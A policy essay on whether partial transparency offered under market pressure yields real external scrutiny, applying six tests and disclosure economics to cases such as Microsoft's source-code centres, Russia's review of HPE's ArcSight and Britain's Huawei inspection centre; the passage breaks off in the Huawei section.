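# Does partial transparency offered under market pressure produce real external scrutiny?

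## What counts as partial transparency and as real scrutiny

Partial transparency means opening part of a product, its data or its records to some people, on terms the owner sets. Companies often turn to it when customers, rivals or regulators distrust them. They may share source code (the human-readable instructions from which engineers build a program), release the results of drug trials, or let outsiders query an AI model but not download it. The practical question is whether outsiders then look, whether they find anything, whether they can say so, and whether anything changes.

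The security-software company Kaspersky (2022) counted just over 25 visits since 2018 to the centres where it shows its source code, and said visitors only occasionally reviewed the code itself. In Britain, a team inspecting equipment from the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei found "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering, which the team's oversight board reported in March 2019, according to the law firm Skadden (2019).

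### The terms

Market pressure means the threat of losing sales, customers or access to a market. It can come from buyers, rivals, or a government that can exclude the product. Kaspersky announced its transparency programme in October 2017, after the US government had barred federal agencies from using its software and the retailer Best Buy had stopped selling it (Fortune, 2017).

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) defines external scrutiny as involving people whom an AI developer does not employ in producing information about its systems. A consultant whom the company picks, pays and can silence would meet this definition, although the paper later treats independence as a requirement for scrutiny that works. A stricter definition suits the question better: examination by people the developer does not control, who can find faults, report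 them and cause a response.

In AI policy, structured access means letting outsiders use or study a model through controlled channels without giving them the model itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed it mainly as a way to deploy AI safely. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, and prevents users from modifying or copying it. Developers can also use structured access to allow scrutiny, for instance by letting academics remotely test the inner workings of a private model. But investigators who use a channel built for customers get only the access customers get, unless the developer grants more.

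### Six tests

Six questions separate an offer of access from scrutiny in the strict sense. The examples in the table are invented.

| Test | Question | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Did anyone look? | Three engineers spend a month reading the code | A reading room opens and nobody books it |
| Depth | Could they see enough? | Reviewers read everything, run it and question staff | Reviewers see a few files that the owner chose |
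| Match | Was it the thing in use? | Reviewers rebuild the program and get the file customers run | The owner shows an older version |
| Independence | Could the owner steer them? | A regulator picks and pays the reviewers | The owner picks them, pays them and sets their questions |
| Publication | Could they say what they found? | Reviewers publish without needing consent | A contract keeps the findings secret |
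| Effect | Did anything change? | The owner fixes the fault, or buyers leave | The same fault turns up a year later |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

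The match test is easy to overlook, because a reviewer can do careful work on the wrong object. Anderljung and colleagues use Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, as an example of how a company can game a fixed test. With software, reviewers can confirm the match by establishing binary equivalence, which proves that the program running in a product came from the source code they inspected. That proof covers only one version, and Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding may mislead within days or weeks.

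For reviewers to be independent, according to Anderljung and colleagues, a developer has to give up some control over who they are, who pays them, what they may ask and how, what they may see, and what happens to the results. They cite the energy company Enron, whose auditors missed a continuing fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers. Payment does not always corrupt reviewers, but it creates a motive. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, gives the example of bond ratings, where the company issuing the bond chooses the rating agency and pays its fee. It also reports that, in theory, the public record can be too favourable even when every agency is unbiased, if the issuer collects several ratings and discloses only the ones it likes. An owner that commissions several honest code reviews could likewise publish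 only the favourable ones.

Anderljung and colleagues have their own checklist of six requirements: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. Most of these are things reviewers need before they start. The checklist has no direct counterpart to use or effect, and a programme can meet every requirement on paper even if no reviewer takes part.

### Offers of access and counts of faults

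In a statement from Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman Guo Ping answered the British report partly by pointing out that the company lets authorities review its source code, which makes its security assurance "verifiable". People had reviewed the code in that case, but a claim can stay verifiable for years without anyone verifying it. A review takes travel, staff time and rare skills, and when one customer finds a fault, all the others benefit too, so each may reasonably hope that somebody else has done the work. Kaspersky itself suggested that code reviews were rare because organisations lacked the capacity to evaluate a product's security.

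An offer to let experts inspect code can have a deterrent effect even if nobody takes it up, because a company that might receive an expert visitor any week has a reason to keep its code in order. The strength of that reason depends on the chance that a competent visitor comes, sees the relevant part and can speak about it afterwards. An owner that approves each visitor and each topic can push that chance close to zero, so an outsider cannot infer a deterrent effect from the offer alone.

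Counts of reported faults have a similar weakness. The expected number of reports is roughly the number of faults present, times the share that reviewers find, times the share of those that they are free and willing to report. If reviewers report everything they find, a product with 10 faults produces four reports when they find 40 per cent of them, and a product with 400 faults produces the same number when they find 1 per cent. Without some measure of how hard reviewers looked, readers cannot tell whether four reports reflect careful engineering or neglect. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* lists 59 reports of minor vulnerabilities over five years from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and that total could reflect either.

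Willingness to report also matters. Dranove and Jin cite research on the auction site eBay in which only half of buyers left feedback and less than 1 per cent of it was negative. Researchers attributed this to buyers' wish to be nice and their fear that sellers would retaliate. A reviewer who needs the owner's permission for the next visit has a similar reason to avoid criticism.

### Why a firm under pressure discloses

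The standard economic explanation for why companies volunteer for openness, even if it is a risk, goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Both showed that a seller who can cheaply prove a product's quality will do so, even when the quality is mediocre, because sensible buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling.

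Grossman gives the example of a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers can conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

With several firms, disclosure happens in steps. Suppose four firms sell products worth 100, 70, 40 and 10 to a buyer. Each firm knows its own product's value, while buyers know the four values but not which firm each belongs to. If no firm discloses, buyers pay the average, 55. The firms with products worth 100 and 70 can get more by proving their quality, so they disclose. Buyers then know that a silent firm's product is worth either 40 or 10, so they pay 25. At that price, the firm with the product worth 40 gains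 by disclosing too. Buyers can then infer that the one firm still silent has the product worth 10.

If disclosure costs 20, the firm worth 100 still discloses, and the silent firms then average 40. The firm worth 70 would net 50 by disclosing, so it discloses too, and the price of a silent firm drops to 25. The firm worth 40 would net only 20 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the worst firm. Dranove and Jin describe the general result that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose.

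Market pressure lowers what buyers will pay for a firm that discloses nothing. If a ban or a scandal persuades buyers that any silent firm is as bad as the worst one, a silent firm earns 10 instead of 25, and the firm worth 40 now does better by paying for disclosure. Buyers' suspicion is enough to produce this result even without a competitor, as Grossman showed for a monopolist.

The most important conditions for all this to end in full disclosure are that disclosure is cheap, that buyers can check it, and that they know what is missing. A limited programme can fail to meet any of these conditions.

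Grossman set aside cases where information is expensive to communicate, such as a doctor explaining a contribution to ulcer research, which might require giving the patient four years of medical training. Source code often presents the same problem. Displaying it costs the owner little, but a buyer who wants to learn anything from it must hire people who can read it.

Checking fails when a reviewer cannot tell whether the code on the screen matches the product on sale. If a non-disclosure agreement limits what the reviewer may reveal, to whom and when, the check also fails for other buyers, who have only the owner's account of the visit. And if buyers cannot tell a product that passed an inspection from one whose maker merely offers inspections, the firm worth 10 can open a centre too. Once all four firms have one, having a centre no longer helps buyers tell the firms apart, and the price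 returns to 55.

The condition about missing information is the most demanding. Milgrom points out that the basic model requires buyers to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also works out a version in which a salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can take in only a few. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, and so is not fooled, but never learns how much worse it is.

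Real people seem less suspicious than that. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which informed senders chose what to disclose to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. In the four-firm example, buyers like these might go on paying 55 for a firm that discloses nothing, and the firm worth 40 would then have no reason to disclose. A company that is open about one part of its work and closed about the rest can benefit in the same way if its customers do not ask about the rest.

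The theory also assumes that the seller already knows the quality of the product, a limitation that matters a good deal for software and AI. Unravelling can bring out only the faults that a company knows about, so somebody still has to search for the ones that nobody has found yet.

### Reasons to keep some things closed

Complete openness is not the right standard, because there are good reasons to keep some information confidential. If a company published its trade secrets, a competitor could copy its designs without paying for the research behind them. Privacy also justifies limits, since records of patients or social media users belong in part to people who never agreed to their release. Security is a reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, such as an unrepaired flaw. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits of AI companies than exist today, accept that many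 details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

In AI, the most important reason for withholding information is the risk of misuse. Shevlane argues that selective publication works badly for technology that people can use for both good and harm, because the knowledge needed for good uses is usually enough for harmful ones too. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole system. Developers also cannot take information back after releasing it, or stop recipients from passing it on. These problems support giving access instead through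 an interface that the developer can monitor and shut off.

Each of these reasons supports particular limits, and a given restriction may not fit the reason behind it. The need to protect users from an unrepaired flaw can justify delaying publication, but hardly withholding it permanently. Trade secrecy can justify having reviewers read code on the owner's premises, but it does not explain why the owner should choose which files they read. Whoever controls access can in effect veto scrutiny, as Anderljung and colleagues observe. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere worry about misuse from a wish to avoid embarrassment. Shevlane argues that structured access need not mean secrecy, and that developers could hand decisions about access to others or governments could regulate those decisions.

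### The choice of cases

The following sections cover ten cases: four from software, three from other fields (platform data, drug trials and company reporting) and three practices of AI developers. In each, an owner under identifiable pressure opened part of what it held, and enough of the record is public to apply at least some of the six tests. The pressure ranges from the threat of a national ban to the demands of investors.

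The ten cases are not a random sample. They probably exclude programmes that nobody used and nobody wrote about, and companies that faced the same pressure but refused to open anything. Scandals and official inquiries are probably over-represented because they are well documented. The cases can show how scrutiny succeeds or fails under particular terms, but not how often partial transparency works in general.

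## Microsoft's source-code programmes for governments

In the early 2000s Microsoft risked losing government customers to Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The German government said in June 2002 that it would standardise on Linux, and signed a support contract with IBM. Germany's interior minister, Otto Schily, said the alternative to Windows gave the state more independence as a large customer. *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* (Galli, 2003) reports that more than 75 other government customers had made similar moves before Germany did.

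Suspicion also played a part. The analyst Joe Wilcox pointed out in TechNewsWorld's *Microsoft, Proprietary Code and the Shared Source Initiative* that foreign buyers might fear the software contained back doors (hidden ways in) for the US government. Such fears could hurt Microsoft even if they were false.

Microsoft's executives denied that Linux was safer, and analysts at the Aberdeen Group supported them. The analysts found that, of 29 security advisories a US coordination centre had issued by October 2002, 16 concerned Linux or other open-source products and seven concerned Microsoft's. Like other counts of reported faults, this one is weak evidence of which system was safer, because far more people could search the Linux code than the Windows code.

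### Who could see the code, and on what terms

Microsoft started the Shared Source Initiative in May 2001, as a family of licences that let selected customers, computer makers, academics and others view parts of its code. Microsoft later said that a million people had access to Windows code through the initiative. That figure is weak evidence of scrutiny, because most of those people had other reasons to look. Microsoft still runs the initiative and describes its purpose as debugging and reference, which mainly helps engineers whose own products have to work with Windows.

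The Government Security Program followed in January 2003, offering national governments free access to Windows code so that they could run "robust security analyses and audits" (Microsoft, 2003). NATO and Russia had already signed. Boris Girichev, who headed the organisation that signed for Russia, said the lack of source code had limited the authorities' desire to use Microsoft products.

About 60 of the world's 193 countries qualified for the programme, and about 30 governments and organisations had signed up by the autumn of 2004, when Microsoft added Office to it (Bekker, *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office*). To qualify, a country mainly needed laws that would discourage its government from appropriating Microsoft's intellectual property. This condition protected Microsoft and did not test a government's skill at finding flaws. Microsoft seems to have applied it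 flexibly, since China joined early despite its poor reputation on copyright. The security consultant Richard Forno noted that China was a huge market that Microsoft wanted to enter.

Participants could read more than 100 million lines of code through a website that required a smart card and opened only from approved locations. Microsoft showed some parts only at its headquarters in Redmond. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft source code gets a look*, officials on tours of one or two weeks could see these parts, which included other companies' code, cryptographic elements and what Microsoft called high-value intellectual property. Participants could modify the code only in limited cases, together with Microsoft. Microsoft did not disclose the licence's other restrictions, so outsiders could not tell how freely a participant might talk about a flaw.

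Just by reading the source code, an inspector who knows the field can follow how Windows checks a password, compare the design with the documentation and notice some coding mistakes. Reading helps most when the inspector already suspects a particular flaw, because they can quickly find the relevant lines by searching.

Inspectors cannot confirm that source code matches the shipped product just by reading it, because they need to build the program themselves and compare the result. Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment also had trouble matching code to product. Inspectors who cannot alter the code cannot add checks that record what it does as it runs, or repair a flaw themselves. If they also may not publish the code, they cannot show other experts the lines they are criticising. Critics of Linux can do this, as could critics of Swiss Post's voting software once its code was released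 on open terms.

The amount of code is another obstacle. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines an hour, which is fast for security work, would need 100,000 hours to read it all once, or about 50 working years. In a two-week visit, the same reviewer would read 80,000 lines. Wilcox thought there was too much code for anyone to steal Microsoft's intellectual property in a quick look, but the volume would also prevent a reviewer from quickly confirming that Windows had no back doors.

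### The programme today

Distrust of American software grew again in 2013, after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, promised centres where governments could "confirm there are no back doors", according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft opened the first in Redmond in 2014 and others in Brussels, Singapore and Brasília over the next two years.

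In its current description of the *Government Security Program*, Microsoft counts four centres and more than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations. Microsoft (2015) counted 44 agencies. Besides the code, members get technical documents, threat data and a channel to the company's security teams.

Officials still do most of their reading online. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* describes a portal where named officials can browse and search the code of Windows, Office and several server products, but not change it. Agencies must typically review code there before they visit a centre. Microsoft says this makes visits more valuable, which is reasonable, since a team that arrives with specific questions will use its time better. But it also makes an agency without staff who can read the code unlikely to reach a centre. And because Microsoft runs the portal,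 it could presumably see what each agency searches for, which might deter an agency that wanted to keep its suspicions private.

Accounts differ on what visitors to the centres can do. When the Singapore centre opened, Siew (2016), in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments*, wrote that governments could go through the code with their own tools. The free-software news site FOSS Force wrote that Microsoft supplied the tools, and that inspections would "almost certainly" take place on Microsoft's computers. Reuters, in a report published in Fortune (2016), could not establish whether visitors to the Brasília centre could run the deep analysis needed to uncover back doors.

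FOSS Force objected to the whole arrangement, arguing that a government that needs such a centre already doubts Microsoft and so has little reason to trust a room the company controls. The site wanted inspectors to work in their own laboratory or an independent partner's. Its objection applies more strongly to ordinary flaws, which inspectors without the right tools can miss even if Microsoft hides nothing, than to deliberate fraud. To commit fraud, Microsoft would have to fool dozens of agencies, some of them serving rival states, and one discovery would ruin the programme.

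### What the reviews produced

Microsoft publishes a membership figure in its programme description, but no figures for visits, hours of review, flaws found or flaws fixed. Neither its own accounts nor the press reports cited above mention any flaw that a participating government found or any review that one published. Universities had access to Microsoft code for research and training well before 2001, but these accounts mention no security findings from that work either.

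Participants' public comments came at the start. Girichev called the 2003 agreement "a significant step forward" when Russia signed it. In 2004 Steve Marsh, a British Cabinet Office official, said access to the Office code "will help" the government understand its security. An unnamed Brazilian official welcomed the Brasília centre when it opened and said its aim was to show that there were no traps. All three described what they expected from access, and none reported a result.

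Governments may have reviewed the code without leaving a public record. Microsoft lets each government decide whether to disclose even its membership. A security agency that finds a flaw would normally report it privately, to avoid helping attackers before a fix is ready, and it might let the finding influence its purchases without telling anyone. It might also keep the flaw secret for its own spying. Outsiders cannot distinguish any of these cases from an agency that signed the agreement and never logged in, so they cannot check whether the programme passed the tests of use and effect.

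The main benefit for Microsoft was trust. Craig Mundie, then a chief technology officer at the company, said government customers had asked for a way to assess the products they deployed. Jason Matusow, who managed the Shared Source Initiative, said access to source code did not create trust by itself and the programme went well beyond it. Forno's "gut feeling" was that Microsoft wanted "the appearance of openness", since the code was shared and not open. *Office Source for Governments* (Helm, 2004) described the commercial effect more neutrally, saying the programme weakened one of the main advantages of open-source products. This could happen even if nobody found a flaw, as long as purchasing officials accepted the right to inspect the code as a substitute for open code. Not all of them did. China signed but, according to TechNewsWorld, still leaned towards open-source software.

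There was one public allegation about how a participant had used its access. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, US diplomats raised concerns about Topsec, a Chinese security company. Topsec had grown out of the agency that signed Microsoft's agreement for China in 2003. The diplomats thought China might have used the Windows code to develop attacks, according to The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010). The allegation remained a suspicion, but it raises the question of whom a reviewer works for, which an American company's dealings with Russia later made public.

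### The ArcSight review

The ArcSight program collects activity records from across a computer network and alerts analysts to signs of an attack. The US military relied on it heavily, including on the network that carries its classified messages. In 2016 ArcSight's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), let the Russian company Echelon inspect the source code. Reuters revealed this in October 2017, in a report that Fortune republished as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017).

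The pressure came from the Russian government, whose certification HPE needed to sell ArcSight to the country's public sector. Echelon did the review for FSTEC, the Russian defence agency that handles such certification. Russia asks for these reviews partly to make sure that US intelligence services have not hidden spying tools in the software.

HPE said the reviewers worked under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code left the building. Such rules prevent copying, but a skilled reviewer can still remember a flaw, which may take up only a few lines of code.

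HPE said the review found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and declined to give details. That statement does not rule out ordinary programming errors, which attackers can also exploit. Echelon would not discuss the review, citing a non-disclosure agreement with HPE. Its directors wrote in a 2014 paper that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed. It may well have found some in ArcSight, but nobody has said so publicly.

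Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he must report any vulnerability to the Russian government, though only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform the developer first and then submit a report to a government database. If they follow that order, HPE has a chance to fix the flaw before Russian officials read about it. Customers elsewhere stay exposed until they install the fix, and they do not know that a foreign government may have a description of the flaw.

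The Pentagon was one of those customers. Its network agency said HPE had not told it about the review, and that military contracts did not require vendors to do so. The agency had not asked for a source code review of its own before buying ArcSight, so a laboratory working for Russia had studied the code more closely than the agency had.

The case does well on some of the six tests. Echelon examined the source code, was apparently able to do so closely, and did not answer to HPE. But it answered to the Russian state, and the non-disclosure agreement kept its findings from everyone else. Other users could benefit only if HPE fixed what Echelon reported.

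It is uncertain how much danger the review created. Greg Martin, a former ArcSight security architect, called it "a huge security vulnerability". Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that attackers would first have to get past firewalls and other defences. Reuters found no attack traceable to the review. In a further report, published by The World as *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018), Reuters found that Russian authorities had also reviewed SAP, Symantec and McAfee products used by US agencies. It again found no attack linked to a review. This is only limited reassurance, since a careful attacker would leave few signs of where the knowledge came from.

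### Refusals and a disclosure law

Symantec had stopped allowing such reviews in early 2016. It told Reuters that one of the laboratories was not independent enough from the Russian government, according to Fortune (2017). Its chief executive, Greg Clark, later told Volz and Schectman (2017), in *Symantec CEO says source code reviews pose unacceptable risk*, that he had seen no "smoking gun" but thought the business Symantec might win was not worth the risk of losing its customers' confidence. He also admitted that the choice was easier because Symantec sold little in Russia.

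After the ArcSight report, market pressure from Washington led other companies to restrict the source-code reviews they had allowed in order to sell in Russia. McAfee ended government-mandated reviews. Micro Focus, the British company that had just bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive's approval for any review.

In 2018 Congress passed a law that requires companies to tell the Pentagon if they have let countries such as China or Russia examine software that the US military uses. Companies must address any resulting risk in a way that satisfies the Pentagon, or lose the contract. The law also creates a database of the examined software, which the public can request to see, according to *Congress Passes Bill Forcing Tech Companies To Disclose Foreign Software Probes*, a Reuters report published by VOA. Tommy Ross of the Software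 Alliance, an industry group, said companies feared having to choose between American and foreign markets.

The Pentagon did not propose the contract rule needed to implement the law until November 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and it does not seem to have issued a final version since. The proposed rule covers code reviews since August 2013 and would apply to ordinary commercial software. A company that shows its code to Chinese or Russian agencies, as Microsoft has, would presumably have to report it. The Pentagon would then know that a foreign government had reviewed the code, but not what it had found.

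The proposed rule exempts open-source software, which the Russian and Chinese governments can also read. The exemption makes sense if the danger is unequal access. When a foreign agency reads public code, American agencies and independent experts can check the same code for flaws and warn everyone. HPE decided who could inspect ArcSight's source code, and its American customers did not know that anyone had inspected it.

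## Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment

The inspectors who examined Huawei's equipment for Britain worked under an Oversight Board, which published a report every year from 2015 to 2021. These reports give enough detail to apply all six tests, whereas the governments that read Microsoft's code have published no reviews of it.

The inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei wanted to supply Britain's telephone and broadband networks, but the government saw risks in a Chinese supplier and could shut the company out. Huawei therefore agreed to let the centre examine products that mattered to national security and that network operators had installed or ordered. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the government allowed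 Huawei equipment in the main networks only under safeguards that included the centre's work.

### Ownership and control

Huawei owned and paid for the centre, as the trade publication Capacity Media noted in *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible in 2020, said this was to protect Huawei's intellectual property, according to the news site Verdict. This arrangement let Huawei give its source code to a subsidiary without handing it to a foreign government.

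In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether this arrangement made the centre independent enough of Huawei's headquarters. It recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ the staff or, failing that, that the centre have stronger oversight and the government a bigger role in choosing staff. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, followed that December, and the Oversight Board began work in early 2014.

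The centre stayed part of Huawei, but the government controlled much of what it did. GCHQ led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. All permanent staff needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and in 2017 three recruits who had already started work failed the vetting and had to leave. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, approved the yearly work plan after agreeing priorities with the operators and the inspectors.

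Huawei could not hold back the findings either. From 2012 the inspectors sent their results to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the inspectors could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected their networks, as they did in 2019. By contrast, Echelon, the laboratory that reviewed ArcSight for Russia, needed the developer's permission before sharing its findings.

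The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Two managers from Huawei's British business, the head of the inspection centre, officials, and representatives of the operators BT and Vodafone also had seats. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. Except in the yearly report, members could not disclose what they learned without the consent of the information's owner. From 2018 to 2021 the Board approved each report unanimously, so Huawei's own executives endorsed the criticism. That makes the findings hard to dismiss as political, although the wish for unanimity may have softened some wording.

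In a 2019 answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the government refused to say which equipment the inspectors had examined, calling that information commercially sensitive.

### Auditing the inspectors' independence

The Board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young each year to check whether the inspectors could work without undue influence from Huawei. The government paid for the audit, whereas in company reporting auditors often depend on the company for their fee. But Huawei's deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor, and the audit's scope started from a letter in which Huawei set out the centre's independence.

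Auditors with security clearance tested the centre's procedures for budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and cooperation with the rest of Huawei. For example, they checked whether Huawei had delivered equipment on time and looked for evidence that the NCSC had approved the work plan.

The Board excluded three subjects from Ernst & Young's audit. The firm did not judge whether a centre of this kind was a suitable way to test Huawei's products, so the audit did not address the committee's basic objection of 2013. The firm did not assess the inspectors' skill or the quality of their tests. It also did not examine who could enter the building or get into its computers. The government covered some of these gaps. Its security teams approved the building, and the NCSC reviewed the inspectors' competence every year and repeatedly called it world-class. But the NCSC also directed the centre's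 work, so it was partly judging its own programme.

The auditors found mostly minor problems. One early audit included advice about the centre's cleaners, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. The audit for 2019 found that Huawei had received three inspection reports before the inspectors formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat.

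Late deliveries were a more persistent problem, which the auditors reported year after year. In the audit for 2017, staff told them that the delivery deadline was "aspirational". In 2019 Huawei missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a review. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, though the Board was satisfied that these delays had not harmed the centre's work.

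The audit for 2020 also found that the letter giving the centre's director authority over money, staff and purchasing had lapsed on 20 December. Huawei later issued a new one, but the lapse showed that the director's powers depended on Huawei renewing the letter.

The Board disclosed the most serious problem that year, which was not among the auditors' four findings. A "contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board attributed this to uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament and gave no further details. In the same report it concluded that the arrangements for the centre's independence had worked "robustly and effectively". Both statements could be true, because the audit tested the centre's internal procedures, and a contract can restrict inspectors even when they follow every procedure.

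### Matching the code to the equipment

Engineers use software tools to translate source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that network equipment runs.

To establish binary equivalence, inspectors first need the complete source code and a copy of the build environment, meaning the tools, settings and supporting files the manufacturer used. They then build the product themselves and compare the result with the version the manufacturer released to customers. The two versions need not be identical, since a build may record harmless details such as the time it was made, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. Finally, they check that the operator's equipment is running the released version.

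The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all the code, and it finished a year later, three months ahead of schedule. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had therefore worked from incomplete code for about six years, even though they had government backing, security clearance and a secure building.

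Access to the full source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei examined four products from different parts of its range and found the same fault in all of them. After considerable work by Huawei and the inspectors, one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, could be built repeatably, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. For the other products, nobody could show that the code in Banbury matched the code running in British networks, which was one reason the Board offered only "limited assurance" in 2018.

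The inspectors then looked for the cause, and the Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes what they found. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. Poor records also made it hard to tell what a given version contained. The inspectors and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign the whole process, and the Board doubted that pursuing binary equivalence would be useful until Huawei had done so.

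The failed match was itself useful evidence, because a manufacturer that cannot say exactly what went into a product cannot be sure that a repair made to one version has reached the others. Reviewers who only read the code would have had no reason to discover the problem.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the inspectors had verified equivalence for eight product builds. Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The Board again counted eight builds for 2020, without saying whether they were new. Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had the right code. The Board had pointed out in 2019 that equivalence does not show whether the code is well written or secure.

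### What the inspectors found

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. It aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product in Britain at least once every two years, and also tested groups of products in copies of operators' networks. Nobody could read all the code line by line, so the inspectors built tools to scan it.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | The Board's view of Huawei |
|---|---|---|
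| 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance; lack of progress "disappointing" |
| 2018 | 39 | "No material progress" |
| 2019 | 42 | "Limited progress" |
| 2020 | 24 | Known faults repaired; "no overall improvement" in quality |

The fall in 2020 was largely due to the pandemic, because staff could do their most sensitive work only inside the secure building.

In 2018 the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and in 2019 they reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's engineering had become worse. It could make that judgement because it knew how thoroughly the inspectors had searched, which most readers of a fault count do not know.

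Many of the flaws were basic, including default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors in code that the public could reach. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors mainly found careless engineering, which attackers from any country could exploit, whereas much of the political suspicion of Huawei concerned deliberate sabotage.

The most serious published case came in 2019, when the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks. The code that handled messages from users was so poor that operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. The NCSC told Huawei to repair the flaws, rewrite the code and redesign the product's security.

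Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. Huawei also rewrote much of the code, but the NCSC had required it to rewrite all of it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities and rewritten more of the code, and the inspectors had rechecked that code. Without this follow-up, the NCSC might have recorded the first repair as a success.

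Huawei's way of releasing software made inspection harder. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of the same 5G base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with phones, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from one worldwide product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on other countries' reviews of Huawei equipment. For the same reason, foreign buyers could not assume that the British findings applied to their own equipment.

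The inspectors had no veto over what operators installed. One operator went ahead with a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move later to a version that the centre could examine. The operator had still not done so when the Board published its 2018 report.

### Replacing an outdated operating system

Readers of the Board's reports can follow one repair for more than three years. In September 2017, NCSC staff visiting Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen found that the company was not properly managing some software it bought from other firms. This included an old operating system that ran on a very large number of circuit boards in British networks. Its supplier would end mainstream support in 2020, but Huawei had promised longer support for many of the products that used it. Once mainstream support ended, operators could find it harder to get repairs for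 newly discovered flaws.

Huawei had not noticed the problem itself, and work in the networks did not begin for 18 months. Huawei bought extended support from the supplier, but this did not correct the system's weak internal defences. In early 2019 the NCSC still saw no credible plan. Huawei then agreed with operators either to replace the boards or to move them to its own operating system, but the NCSC judged the plans for maintaining that system unsustainable.

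By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards. They dealt with a further 35 per cent in 2020, and another 23 per cent went out of support that year. The remaining 25 per cent were still in use and supported but had not been fixed.

Three years after the discovery, Huawei and the operators had therefore fixed just over half the boards. The 23 per cent left the programme because of their age, and the Board did not say how many of those boards the operators had removed. Still, the work often required engineers to visit sites across the country during a pandemic, and the Board called the progress in 2020 "remarkable". It expected another year's work to make the danger manageable.

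### Did the inspections change anything?

Huawei usually fixed the faults the inspectors reported, and in 2020 it fixed all of them in line with the NCSC's expectations. But the inspectors kept finding new faults of the same kind because Huawei had not corrected the way it developed software.

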